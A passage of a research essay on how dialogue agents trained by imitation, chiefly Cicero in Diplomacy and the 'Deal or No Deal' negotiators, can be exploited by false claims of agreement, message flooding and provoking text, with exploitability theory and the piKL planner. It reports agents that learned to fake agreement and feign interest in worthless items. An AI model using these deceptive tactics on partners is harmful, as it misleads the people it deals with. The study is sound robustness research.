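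Inserting false thanks should work under both explanations, so it is a poor way to distinguish them. The researcher adds the sentence to randomly chosen training conversations and keeps the orders that the players really gave. In those examples, thanks are no longer correlated with agreement, whether or not the model can see the agreement, and the model learns something close to P(action | do(message)). This assumes that people would have given the same orders after receiving a puzzling message. With too many insertions, the agent would also stop responding to honest thanks.

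Giving extra weight to the few false thanks already in the logs is not an equivalent fix. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that such methods change which situations count most in training, but not the relationship between what the imitator observes and what the expert did. If the conversation shows that nobody agreed, the extra weight makes the model attend to that. But if the model can't see whether anyone agreed, honest and false thanks look the same, and it can only learn the average of what followed them.

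Recent evidence from robotics supports the idea that missing examples can be the main problem. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that learn from demonstrations and must remember their past actions. In one simulated task, the robot enters a seven-digit password and must track how many digits it has entered. Extra training in reporting that number made the network more accurate on demonstrations it hadn't seen, but when the robot acted on its own, the network's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%. The share of passwords entered correctly fell from 56% to 19%. The paper concludes that the main limit was the narrow range of histories in the training data, since neither the network's design nor the training objective could make up for it.

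The same thing could happen if Cicero's builders tried an obvious repair to its action model, which is to train it on human logs to report whether the players have reached an agreement. The model might become very good at this in ordinary games while relying even more on thanks as a sign of agreement.

Sobol Mark and colleagues had more success when they replaced the full history with a few important moments, such as each press of a button. On real robots, their success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative they tested. For Diplomacy, the action model could receive a short list of proposals that both players had accepted instead of the raw conversation. False thanks would then have no effect unless they got onto the list, so the program compiling it would have to look for England's own acceptance and ignore Russia's claim that England had accepted.

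### Gullibility and sycophancy

A false claim of agreement is about England's own words, so England can check it against the messages it sent. A person with six conversations going at once might briefly wonder whether he had said yes, but he could scroll up and look. A gullible player, by contrast, believes claims that he has no way to check. For example, if Russia warns England that Germany is about to attack, England can't read Germany's private messages and has to decide whether to trust Russia.

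This difference suggests why the trick works on an imitation agent. Players often lie about their plans because such lies are hard to detect, so the logs contain many examples of people doubting them. Few players would bother to lie to someone about what that person has agreed to, since the listener would notice at once. Such lies will therefore be rare in the logs, and an agent trained on the logs gets little practice at resisting them. If this is right, the agent should be harder to fool with false warnings about Germany than with false thanks, while a merely gullible player would fall for the warnings more easily.

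Sycophancy is the tendency of AI assistants to agree with users or flatter them. A common explanation is that developers train assistants on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Cicero's imitation policy was not trained on such ratings, and its loss did not reward it for pleasing Russia. An imitation agent can still look eager to please, because friendly messages and friendly moves go together in the human games it learns from. A player can exploit this by sending many friendly messages.

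Changing the wording would help to distinguish a sycophantic agent from an imitation agent. Russia could say how much it would like England to go to Belgium without claiming that England had agreed. A sycophantic agent should give in to this as readily as to the thanks. An imitation agent should respond roughly as people do to a request, and in the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues studied, people usually didn't adopt the moves that others suggested. Russia could also write something hostile that implies an agreement, such as "I can't believe you promised France you'd go to Belgium. You'll regret it." A sycophantic agent would then have no reason to go, because going wouldn't please Russia. An imitation agent might well go, because in human games a player who complains about a promise has usually heard of a real one.

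## How much an opponent gains by talking

In one position, a false thank-you led England to move its army. Bakhtin and colleagues' experiments show how much talk is worth over a whole game. They played one agent against six copies of another for 280 games per pairing. Among seven players, an equal share of the score is 14.3%.

### One talker among six imitation agents

The researchers made one of seven imitation agents more talkative. With identical agents, each averages one-seventh of the score. The program normally calculates how long to wait before sending a message, but in the talkative setting it sent any message due that turn after only 15 seconds. The agent sent about four times as many messages per game, and its score rose to 23.6%. When it sent no messages, its score fell to 1.1%. It chose its moves with the same model in all three cases.

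Cicero also scored higher the more it talked. Against six imitation agents, it scored 13.7% when silent, 32.0% normally and 50.4% when talkative. The talkative version left each opponent with about 8%. Without messages, Cicero's planner did no better than an ordinary imitation agent that could send them.

Bakhtin and colleagues report these average scores (%) for the single agent:

| Single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six copies of Cicero |
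|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0 ± 1.7 | 14.3 |
| Cicero without intents or any filters | 35.5 ± 1.8 | 14.5 ± 1.1 |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8 ± 1.8 | – |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7 ± 1.2 | – |
| Cicero, sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8 ± 1.1 | 10.5 ± 1.0 |
| Cicero, judging positions from human games only | 25.8 ± 1.5 | 8.2 ± 0.8 |
| Talkative Cicero | 50.4 ± 1.9 | 15.7 ± 1.2 |
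| Talkative Cicero without intents or any filters | 52.0 ± 1.9 | – |
| Imitation agent | 14.3 | 4.5 ± 0.5 |
| Imitation agent, sending no messages | 1.1 ± 0.3 | – |
| Talkative imitation agent | 23.6 ± 1.6 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| Diplodocus-High, built for Diplomacy without dialogue | 11.3 ± 1.0 | – |

The margins are about the size that standard errors would be over 280 games. If they are standard errors, a gap of less than five points between two of the higher scores could easily be chance.

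Sending messages helped Cicero far more than reading them. Against the imitation agents, its score fell by 18.3 points when it sent no messages, and by only another 2.9 when it also ignored incoming ones. Talking also helped more than better estimates of a position's value. Cicero normally makes these estimates with a model trained by self-play, and replacing it with one trained only on human games lowered the score by 6.2 points. Diplodocus-High, the leading agent for the game without dialogue, scored below an equal share.

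### Why volume buys goodwill

Bakhtin and colleagues plotted these scores against the number of messages sent and found an almost perfect correlation, with no visible effect of what the messages said. They attribute this to a pattern in human games, where players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to act friendly towards each other. An imitation agent learns this correlation and, as with the false thanks, mistakes a sign of cooperation for a reason to cooperate, so it treats anyone who writes to it often as a friend.

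Suppose that half of a player's neighbours are allies and half are rivals, and that 40% of allies but only 5% of rivals send eight or more messages in a turn. Suppose also that players attack allies 5% of the time and rivals 40% of the time. Without information about messages, the chance that the player attacks a given neighbour is 22.5%. If the neighbour sends eight or more messages, the chance that it is an ally rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.025), or 89%, and the chance of an attack falls to 8.9%. An agent that copies these records will attack such a neighbour 8.9% of the time, even if the neighbour is a program that sends messages on a short timer.

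The agent is more likely to attack a neighbour that stays silent. If 2% of allies and 30% of rivals send nothing, a silent neighbour is an ally only about 6% of the time, and the agent will attack it 38% of the time. The other six players, all imitation agents, are talking to each other and can cooperate against the silent one. That may be why even a strong planner did badly without messages.

Extra messages added 18.4 points to Cicero's score and 9.3 to the imitation agent's, so Cicero gained more from goodwill. A planner can move its armies away from a border where it expects no attack, while an imitation agent leaves them where people usually would. Cicero also predicted these particular opponents well, because its planner starts from an imitation model much like the ones they use.

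Extra messages might instead have helped because an agent that writes four times as often makes more proposals, some of which will lead to joint attacks that benefit both sides. Bakhtin and colleagues didn't vary the number of messages while holding their content fixed, so their games can't rule this out. But if good proposals explained the gain, making the messages worse should have reduced it.

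### Why worse messages did not lower the score

Cicero scored 35.8% against the imitation agents with its nonsense filters off, compared with 32.0% with them on. It scored 35.5% without intents, but that version also had every filter off, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of intents. Neither increase is large enough to be sure of, but there is no sign that either change lowered the score. The talkative version also scored about the same without intents and filters (52.0%) as with them (50.4%).

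The researchers attribute the effect of these changes to Cicero sending more messages. In live games, the nonsense filters rejected about half of the candidate messages, and Cicero may send nothing when a candidate is rejected. Turning the filters off therefore lowers the quality of the messages but increases their number, and the imitation agents responded to the increase.

People would probably respond differently than imitation agents do. Bakhtin and colleagues note that a person who receives a mistaken message may ask for an explanation or cooperate with someone else. A developer who relied on scores against imitation agents would turn off the filters and shorten the timer, producing an agent that sends its allies frequent, nonsensical messages. The researchers conclude that games against imitation agents may not reliably test changes to dialogue. Developers who test assistants on simulated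 users trained on transcripts could make the same mistake if those users reward something that real customers would ignore or dislike.

### Talking to Cicero

Extra messages barely helped against six copies of Cicero. The imitation agent's score rose from 4.5% to 4.8%, and Cicero's own from 14.3% to 15.7%, both within the margin of error. A Cicero that neither sent messages nor used the ones it received scored 10.5%, so dialogue had some value in these games. But the researchers made both changes at once, so the lower score may have come from ignoring messages rather than from not sending them.

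Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether message content matters when copies of Cicero play each other. They ran 180 games with seven copies each, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In 60 games, the three wrote normally. In another 60, only the parts of their messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, the program sent random messages from old human games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year. Messages about actions only had the best results of the three conditions, adding an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

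Copies of Cicero therefore gained little from the number or content of messages. The same experiment with imitation agents would show whether random messages could also make them more cooperative.

### What a best reply would gain

These scores measure what particular agents gained against a fixed population, and a best reply might gain more. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, define exploitability for a game with N players as

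e(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ [max vᵢ(σ, π₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(π)].

Here vᵢ(π) is player i's average score when everyone uses policy π. The other term is the highest score player i could get with any policy σ while the others use π. In Diplomacy the seven values of vᵢ(π) average 14.3%, so exploitability is the best reply's average score minus 14.3 points. The most successful single agent against the six imitation agents scored 52.0%, so their exploitability is at least 37.7 points.

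The true gain is probably higher. Cicero's builders designed it to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talks to, so none of its versions tried to send false thanks or to promise support and then withhold it. An opponent playing a best response could use those tactics whenever they helped.

Gray and colleagues tested how well one player could exploit a cloned policy in Diplomacy without dialogue. The policy was trained on the moves of above-average players. When six players follow a fixed policy, they behave like part of the environment, so the seventh faces an ordinary learning problem. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the cloned policy scored at least 54%. A simpler program, BRBot, looked one turn ahead and scored 69.3%. It chose among the orders to which the cloned policy gave the highest probability for BRBot's own side, and played those it estimated would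 do best if the other six kept following the policy.

They also invited the winner and runner-up of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play against six copies of the cloned policy. Over 35 games, the two experts averaged 22.5%. These games alone would suggest that the policy was exploitable by about 8 points, but BRBot's result puts the figure at 55 or more. Part of the difference arises because the policy was set to stick more closely to its favourite moves against BRBot than against the experts, which made it more predictable. However, the trained agent scored far higher than the experts even when it faced the policy at the same setting.

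BRBot never sent a message, so much of the cloned policy's weakness was in its moves. BRBot's 69.3% isn't directly comparable to the silent Cicero's 13.7%, because the six copies of the cloned policy couldn't use conversation to cooperate against an outsider.

An agent may also be exploitable even when other agents score poorly against copies of it. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents by repeatedly improving their replies to earlier versions. In their main comparison, no agent averaged more than 12.7% against six copies of the strongest. The researchers then searched for exploits by sampling possible orders, testing each against sampled orders from the other players, and choosing the one with the best expected result. They found that all their trained agents were fairly exploitable, and the strongest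 exploiters won 48% of the time.

The same caution applies to Cicero's results. The highest score against six copies was 15.7%, but Bakhtin and colleagues report no search for a best reply to Cicero. Such a search would take a lot of compute, since even the games against six copies took enough that they tested fewer pairings. The results show that sending many messages doesn't work against Cicero, but another tactic might.

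### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In 2017, five years before Cicero, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained an agent to exploit an imitation agent through conversation (*Deal or No Deal?*). They collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of paid online workers negotiated how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each person saw only their own point values for the items, which totalled 10 for the full set. After talking, each person separately entered the agreed division, and both scored zero if the entries conflicted. After ten turns, they could also leave without a deal for zero points.

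Lewis and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the messages and the final division, so the agent learned entirely by imitation. It averaged 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8. When the two sides reached a deal, the gap was wider, with the agent averaging 6.2 points and the people 7.6. They describe the agent as too willing to compromise.

One reason is how such a model picks its words. There are only a few ways to accept an offer but many ways to make a new one, so a particular acceptance is often more probable than a particular counter-offer. Suppose 40% of people would reply "deal" and the other 60% would split evenly between 30 different counter-offers, at 2% each. A model that samples whole replies at these rates accepts 40% of the time. Lewis and colleagues made their model favour probable words by, in effect, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them.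 If this applied to whole replies, acceptance would have a weight of 0.16 and the counter-offers a combined 0.012, so the model would accept 93% of the time. The real procedure works word by word, so the size of the effect would differ, but a model can clearly end up accepting offers more often than the people it copies.

The researchers tried two ways of making the agent pursue points. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model and learned from its scores. The other was planning by rollouts, meaning simulated continuations of the conversation. The program wrote ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the highest average reward. The opponent's points are in brackets:

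| Negotiator | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 (5.5) | 4.7 (5.8) | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 (4.2) | 4.3 (5.0) | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 (5.1) | 5.2 (5.4) | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 (4.2) | 4.6 (4.2) | 57.2% |

Against the imitation model, the combined agent scored 2.9 points more than plain imitation did. This result is closer to a measure of exploitability than the Diplomacy games are, because the agent had practised against that model. But the imitation model lost only 1.3 points, so some of the agent's gain came from better divisions, in which more items went to the side that valued them more.

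Against people, the combined agent scored slightly lower than the plain imitation model. It had learned to keep rephrasing the same demand, and while the imitation model tended to give in, people often preferred to walk away with nothing. A developer who saw only the scores against the imitation model would have thought this agent was by far the best negotiator, much as Cicero looked best without its filters.

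### Pretending to restate a deal

The combined agent also learned to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a different offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest this came from a pattern in the human conversations, where messages beginning "I agree" often came near the end and partners rarely kept negotiating afterwards. Simulated partners would therefore tend to accept whatever followed. If so, the agent learned through trial and error to falsely claim agreement because this worked on a model of human dialogue.

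Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, describe a blunter version. One agent offers its partner two hats ("you get 2 hats"), and the partner replies, "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". The reply seems to restate the offer but adds a hat. They saw this tactic only in models that planned with rollouts. It worked against their other models, but they expected people to find it frustrating.

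Their paper used the same bargaining task with a new model that first picked one of 50 learned message types and then wrote a sentence of that type. The types grouped sentences by their effect on the rest of the conversation. This gave the planner candidates that differed in meaning, whereas the earlier method might produce ten wordings of one offer. In 1,415 conversations with people, models trained only on human dialogue averaged 5.30 points with the older design and 5.42 with the new one. People paired with other people averaged 6.64, and the new model with rollouts reached 7.45.

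The new design also reduced repeated demands. The agent repeated a message word for word in 12% of conversations when reinforcement learning could change all of an older-style model, compared with 1% when it could change only the choice of message type. So the earlier agent's stubbornness came partly from how the researchers trained it, and an agent could pursue points without being stubborn.

Some planning agents also found a tactic that could work on people: they asked for items that were worthless to them and later gave them up as a concession. In one conversation from Lewis and colleagues, the agent valued only the two hats but began by asking for the books as well, then settled for the hats alone and scored 10 points to the person's 6. An imitation agent would seldom do this, because the people in the training conversations were generally honest, whereas a planning agent chooses messages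 for their expected reward, whether or not they are honest.

### Language models as bargainers

Recent language models still concede easily when they bargain. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models acting as buyers often accepted a poor offer within a few turns or revealed the most they could pay. These models had further training after imitation, so copying transcripts may not be the cause. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a fixed seller and rewarded it for the share it captured of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. They blocked seller replies that went below cost to keep the buyer from learning to exploit the seller model's mistakes. They report that the trained buyer also did well against stronger sellers and hostile ones.

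Before this training, the buyer tended to open with an offer close to its full budget, and the first thing it learned was to open much lower. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that opening offers also heavily influenced the final deals between language models. Telling a model what its partner wanted did not reliably improve its results, even though it used the information to infer the partner's preferences accurately. An opponent may therefore gain more from a bold first offer than from a long conversation.

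## How transcripts differ from the situations the agent meets

The distribution gap is the difference between the situations in the training transcripts and those the agent meets in use. The opponents that gained most from imitation agents did things people seldom do in recorded games, such as sending four times the usual number of messages or rephrasing one demand until the partner gave in. The gap has four parts. First, the people in the transcripts knew things that the site didn't record. Second, the agent in use writes much of the conversation it reads. Third, the transcripts come mostly from ordinary players, while the builders want the agent to play like an expert. Fourth, partners can change their behaviour once they learn how the agent responds.

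### Missing context

People on webDiplomacy chat about their lives, other games and faults in the website. Cicero's dialogue model learned to do the same, but its input contained no facts on these subjects, so it made them up. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore had to block about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game".

Let u stand for whatever the writer knew that the log leaves out. A person writes message y with probability p(y | x, u), but the log contains only x and y, so the model learns an average over everything u might have been:

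p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, u) p(u | x).

A player in Sydney who says she will be asleep at the deadline is reporting a fact. A model imitating such messages has no location and doesn't sleep, but it makes these claims as often as people do. If one human message in 100 mentions a time zone, an agent that sends 128 messages a game, Cicero's average, will mention one about once a game. A partner may rely on the claim, for example by waiting for a reply that the agent, playing England, promised to send in the morning.

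The model also tended to call other players "he" regardless of their gender, which its input didn't include. When Bakhtin and colleagues searched the logs for common pronouns, 75% of those they found were masculine and 1% were feminine. Honest messages of thanks may also depend on missing context, such as agreements that weren't recorded.

Sometimes the logs lack information that the agent has when it is used. Players could see how much time was left in a turn, but the site didn't record when turns began and ended. Cicero used a separate model to decide when to send messages and to whom, and this model often scheduled them too close to the deadline for a reply, or even after it. In live games, the developers therefore let the model decide only whether to send a message, and sent it after 15 seconds or when planning finished, whichever was later.

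Better records would have solved the deadline problem, because Cicero could have read the clock as people did, but it would still have had no time zone. More logs of the same kind would solve neither problem, since they only make the estimate of p(y | x) more precise.

### The agent's own messages

During training, people wrote every message in the model's input. In an average game, however, Cicero wrote 128 of the 292 messages it sent or received (44%), and each of these became part of the input for its next message.

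Bakhtin and colleagues found that sending a short, dull message made further short, dull messages likely, and that incoherent messages had the same effect. This is probably because people who reply "ok" are often busy or bored and keep writing that way. The model has learned this pattern, so when it happens to write "ok" itself, it continues as a bored player would. This is a form of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own output as evidence about the world.

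Even a low rate of dull messages can grow in this way. Suppose a model writes a dull message 1% of the time after a lively one and 90% of the time after a dull one. In the long run, the share of dull messages, s, satisfies s = 0.01(1 − s) + 0.9s, so s is about 9%. A test that always used human messages as the history would show a rate close to 1% if few of those messages were dull.

The same tendency can be useful. Cicero's opening messages varied in quality because there was no conversation yet to set the tone. Its builders inserted two messages written by Diplomacy experts into the history, as though Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the one written with this help 73% of the time.

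One broken promise may also make further ones more likely. In the earlier example, four players in five always kept their promises and the fifth broke half of his, so a newcomer had a 10% chance of breaking a promise. If a mistake by the model leads the agent to break one, the agent's record now looks like the fifth player's, and an accurate predictor will put its chance of breaking the next promise at 50%. Nobody has reported testing this in Diplomacy, but a researcher could insert a broken promise into the agent's history and count how many promises it breaks afterwards.

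### How errors add up

Small error rates matter more in long games. If each message has an independent 1% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in 128 messages is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about one in 2,500 messages.

Theorists have asked how much such errors can cost. Let H be the number of decisions in a task, called the horizon, with each decision worth at most one point. Let ε be the rate at which the copy departs from the expert in situations the expert gets into. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the agent somewhere that no demonstration covers, and it earns nothing from then on. The chance that the first mistake comes at decision t is at most ε, and it costs at most H − t + 1 points. Adding these up gives

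expected loss ≤ ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2.

With ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.55 points in a task of 10 decisions and 2.1 points in a task of 20. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the possible loss. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) credits this quadratic growth to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with the usual logarithmic loss doesn't have to grow with the horizon. The result requires a limit on the total score and a model that can represent the expert and isn't too complex to learn.

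The classical bound treats the per-turn error rate ε as fixed as the number of turns H grows, but longer games supply more training examples. If one fixed rule covers every turn, 1,000 games provide 20,000 examples at 20 turns each and 40,000 at 40 turns each. In simple cases, doubling H this way halves ε, so εH, the upper limit on the chance of a mistake somewhere in the game, stays the same. If a whole game is worth at most one point, as it is when players divide a single score, the expected loss is no greater than the chance of a mistake. If every turn is worth up to a point, the expected loss can grow in proportion to H, but not to H².

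Compounding errors are therefore less of an obstacle in principle than the classical bound suggests. But Cicero's imitation models don't fully meet the conditions, because the people they copied acted on information that the models didn't have. How much harm an error does also depends on the partner. A nonsensical message may lose an ally for the rest of the game, or nobody may care. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero's mistakes raised little suspicion because turns lasted only five minutes and people make similar mistakes. They expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder.

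### Average players and experts

A model trained by maximum likelihood learns to imitate the mixture of players in its data. In the webDiplomacy logs, the top 5% of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. A model that imitates the logs will therefore send too few messages, and Bakhtin and colleagues say it would miss important chances to coordinate.

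The skill label in the input only partly solves this. Its highest value, 5, covers roughly the top 20% of players, so a model given this label copies the average of that group. The builders also added rules for when Cicero should write to other players. In the first two years of a game, it tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tried to write to any player with whom its first plan for the turn involved a support, a convoy or a joint attack. The second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of later turns. The builders also had to keep Cicero from writing too often, because too many messages could take the dialogue model outside its training distribution and lead to nonsense.

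An agent that copies average players can play better than they do. If 60% of players find the best orders and the other 40% make many different mistakes, an agent that always plays the most probable orders will find the best ones every time. But if most players make the same mistake, the agent will always make it too. Averaging also can't teach the agent how many messages an expert sends, because average players send fewer.

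In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when an agent imitates people who make many needless moves. They used TEACh, a collection of conversations in which one person, the commander, gives instructions for household tasks such as making coffee, and another, the driver, carries them out in a simulated home. Drivers often did pointless things, like putting an object down and immediately picking it up again. In about a quarter of demonstrations, the driver's actions didn't match the dialogue.

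The researchers compared three models. The Episodic Transformer learned by behavioural cloning to output low-level actions. Symbiote and FILM were built from separate modules and planned in more abstract steps. The table gives the percentage of demonstrations or model runs with each fault, in scenes kept out of training:

| Fault | People | Episodic Transformer | Symbiote | FILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
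| Put an object down and picked it up again | 28.3 | 47.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Any interaction that undid itself | 30.6 | 48.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Handled an unrelated object | 13.6 | 20.3 | 30.6 | 12.1 |

The cloned model showed the first fault far more often than the people it learned from. Min and colleagues also saw it get stuck, repeating a pointless action ten or more times. Feedback from the model's own output would produce this behavior. A person who puts a cup down and picks it up again soon moves on, but a model whose recent history is full of this action may predict that it will continue.

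The other results are less clearly tied to imitation. Symbiote handled unrelated objects more often than the cloned model did. When the driver had asked where an object was and needed the answer to find it in a closed cupboard or similar place, none of the three models completed the task by using the answer. Planning in abstract steps removed the pointless repetitions but didn't get the models to use what they were told.

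Min and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid imitation learning for this kind of task. Their comparison can't support such a general conclusion, because the models differed in design as well as training. They also say it is unclear how their findings transfer to dialogue without a body. Later work has found related failures in robots (Sobol Mark and colleagues) and simulated users (Gul and colleagues). Both did well on human records but badly over a long run of their own actions.

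### Partners who adapt

An agent can also meet people who are looking for its weaknesses. In earlier experiments with Diplomacy without dialogue, several people told the researchers they had tried to identify which player was the program so that they could attack it. They often failed because they could judge only by its moves.

Partly for this reason, Bakhtin and colleagues didn't tell the other players in the 40 league games that Cicero was a program. No message sent during the games suggested that any player believed it was one, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Cicero's league results therefore come from games with players who treated it as a person.

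Tests in ordinary games can greatly understate how easily a hostile partner could provoke an agent into offensive language. The researchers took about 1,300 unfiltered messages that the dialogue model had written in positions from Cicero's games, and their filters for offensive language caught three, or 0.2%. But they found it easy to make the same model write insults by choosing preceding text that provoked them.

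Transcripts of cooperative dialogue contain few false claims of agreement or attempts to probe a partner for weaknesses, so they seldom show how a sensible player responds to either.

### Two policies with the same transcripts

The problem can be stated precisely with a small game in which France has a unit in Paris. Germany speaks first, and either sends a greeting or falsely claims that France agreed to leave Paris. France then holds or leaves. After a greeting, France's best move is to hold, and neither side gains. After the false claim, Germany takes 3 points from France if France leaves, but loses 1 point to France if France holds, because Germany has sent an army forward for nothing.

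Two experts play this game thousands of times. Because the French expert always holds, a false claim would lose Germany a point, so the German expert never makes one. In every transcript, Germany sends a greeting and France holds.

Suppose France can follow one of two policies. The steady policy holds whatever Germany says, while the obliging policy holds after a greeting and leaves after a false claim. Both give a probability of 1 to France's action in every transcript, so their training loss is zero. They also score perfectly on expert games kept out of training. However, Germany can take 3 points from the obliging policy by lying, while it can take nothing from the steady policy, so the obliging policy has an exploitability of 3 and the steady policy has an exploitability of 0.

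Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, explain what the training loss leaves out. They consider a program that recommends actions to a group, such as a navigation app that learned from an earlier version's routes, and ask how much one member could gain by ignoring its advice. The same reasoning applies here. What Germany gains by lying to a copy of the French expert is the sum of three amounts:

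- how much better the lie does against the copy than against the expert;
- what the lie gains against the expert;
- how much better Germany does in ordinary play against the expert than against the copy.

For the obliging policy, the three amounts are 3 − (−1) = 4, −1 and 0, which add up to 3. Imitation makes the third amount small, and the second depends only on the expert. The first depends on what the copy does after a false claim, and no transcript contains a false claim.

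Tang and colleagues construct a game and prove that the copy can visit the same situations as the expert equally often and take the same actions there, yet leave one player with an incentive to deviate that grows in proportion to the length of the game. Even an infinite number of transcripts wouldn't help, because none shows what the expert would have done after the deviation.

### Why no default rule is safe

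A default of ignoring any message unlike those in the logs works in the Paris game but would fail in a second game where the payoffs of the unusual message are reversed. In the second game, Germany's message is a real threat, since Germany gains 3 points if France holds and loses 1 if France leaves. The French expert would leave, so the German expert never sends the message, and the transcripts are identical to those from the first game.

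Suppose France has learned from these transcripts. It cannot tell from them which game it is playing, so it leaves with the same probability p in both games when the unusual message arrives. Germany gains an average of 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points by sending the message in the first game, and 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p in the second. These add up to 2 for every value of p, so Germany gains at least 1 point on average in one of the games. If France leaves with probability 1/2, it loses an average of 1 point in either game.

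Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that for any method that learns from a fixed set of transcripts, there is a two-player zero-sum game in which its policies remain highly exploitable even with unlimited data. This holds even when the method has exact knowledge of how each action changes the state of the game.

A later paper, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025), tightens the result using a game with only three states. The second player chooses between a state that the experts visit and one that they never visit, where the players face a guessing game much like the one with the hidden coin. Entering the unvisited state is a bad move against an expert, who knows how to play there, but it can work against a copy, which has to guess. The transcripts must therefore cover every move that would be sensible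 against the experts, and also the moves that work only against a copy, like the false claim about Paris.

### How rare situations affect the guarantee

Real logs contain some false claims, so the important quantity is the ratio of how often an opponent can create a situation to how often it appears in the logs. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a false claim about Paris, and Germany can make such a claim in every game, the ratio is 1,000.

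Freihaut and colleagues give an upper bound on the exploitability of behavioural cloning that depends on this ratio, which they call a concentrability coefficient. The bound is proportional to the ratio and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of transcripts, so keeping the same bound at a ratio of 1,000 instead of 1 takes a million times as many transcripts. In the later paper, they show that in the worst games any method restricted to a fixed dataset needs a number of transcripts at least proportional to the largest such ratio, which here means 1,000 times as many. The number needed may lie anywhere between these figures, but if a situation never appears in the transcripts, the ratio is infinite and no number is enough.

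Bergerault and colleagues work out when good imitation limits exploitability. A copy of an equilibrium is also an equilibrium if it matches the experts' actions exactly and the experts visit every possible state. A weaker match can also limit exploitability if each expert policy is the best choice whatever the other players do. In that case, with n players, an imitation error of ε and rewards between −1 and 1, no player can gain more than 2nε/(1 − γ)² by deviating. Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the game.

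With two players, an error of 0.01 and an effective length of 10 turns, the bound is 4 points, compared with a maximum possible gain of 20. At an effective length of 100 turns, the bound is 400 points, which exceeds the maximum possible gain of 200, so it guarantees nothing. Diplomacy doesn't meet the condition in any case, because the value of a support order depends on what the ally does.

Outside such special cases, little can be inferred about an agent's exploitability from its measured imitation error. Bergerault and colleagues show that even with full knowledge of the game, computing the lowest exploitability consistent with a given error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, for which no fast general method is known.

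These theorems do not apply directly to Cicero's imitation models, because they assume that the transcripts come from experts playing an equilibrium, which webDiplomacy players do not. The players' mistakes and lies make the logs cover more situations than perfect play would, which helps a learner. But the players can themselves be exploited, so a perfect copy would inherit their weaknesses. The theorems also describe the worst case, and a model trained on internet text may respond sensibly to a message that no Diplomacy log contains.

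### Asking the expert

If transcripts can't show how an expert would answer a false claim, a learner could query the expert. Freihaut and colleagues' first paper describes such a method, MURMAIL. It trains an opponent to steer the game towards states where the learner's policy differs most from the expert's, and queries the expert about what to do there. In a small game built so that the experts' transcripts miss the important states, behavioural cloning failed and MURMAIL learned to play well. When the transcripts covered those states, cloning could need less expert data than MURMAIL.

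The number of questions required is a serious drawback. MURMAIL's guarantee requires a number that grows with the eighth power of the precision, so halving the permitted exploitability takes 256 times as many questions. The later paper replaces MURMAIL with MAIL-WARM, which first explores the game without regard to rewards and needs only four times as many questions for the same halving. But the number of questions MAIL-WARM needs also grows with the cube of the number of states, and in a game with free conversation every different exchange of messages is a different state.

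For Diplomacy, builders would have to choose a few kinds of hostile message and ask strong players how they would respond. Builders could instead insert false thanks into old games, which takes less work but means assuming how an expert would respond. Either approach covers only the tricks that someone has thought of, and an adaptive partner will look for others.

The proofs also assume that the agent doesn't know the scoring rule, but a Diplomacy program does. France couldn't tell the two Paris games apart from the transcripts, but it could if it knew how leaving Paris would affect its score. An agent that can estimate the value of its moves has a reason to hold its position even if it has never seen a false claim before.

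## Planning that weighs the dialogue against the agent's interests

Cicero's planner, piKL, estimates how a move such as leaving Paris would affect France's score. It starts from the imitation model's predictions and departs from them when the gain is large enough. Bakhtin and colleagues credit piKL with removing the vulnerability to false claims of agreement.

### The objective and the update rule

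piKL treats each turn as a separate game in which all players choose their orders at once. The anchor policy τ is an imitation policy, which in Cicero reads both the board and the conversation. piKL assumes that each player i wants a policy πᵢ that maximises

u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

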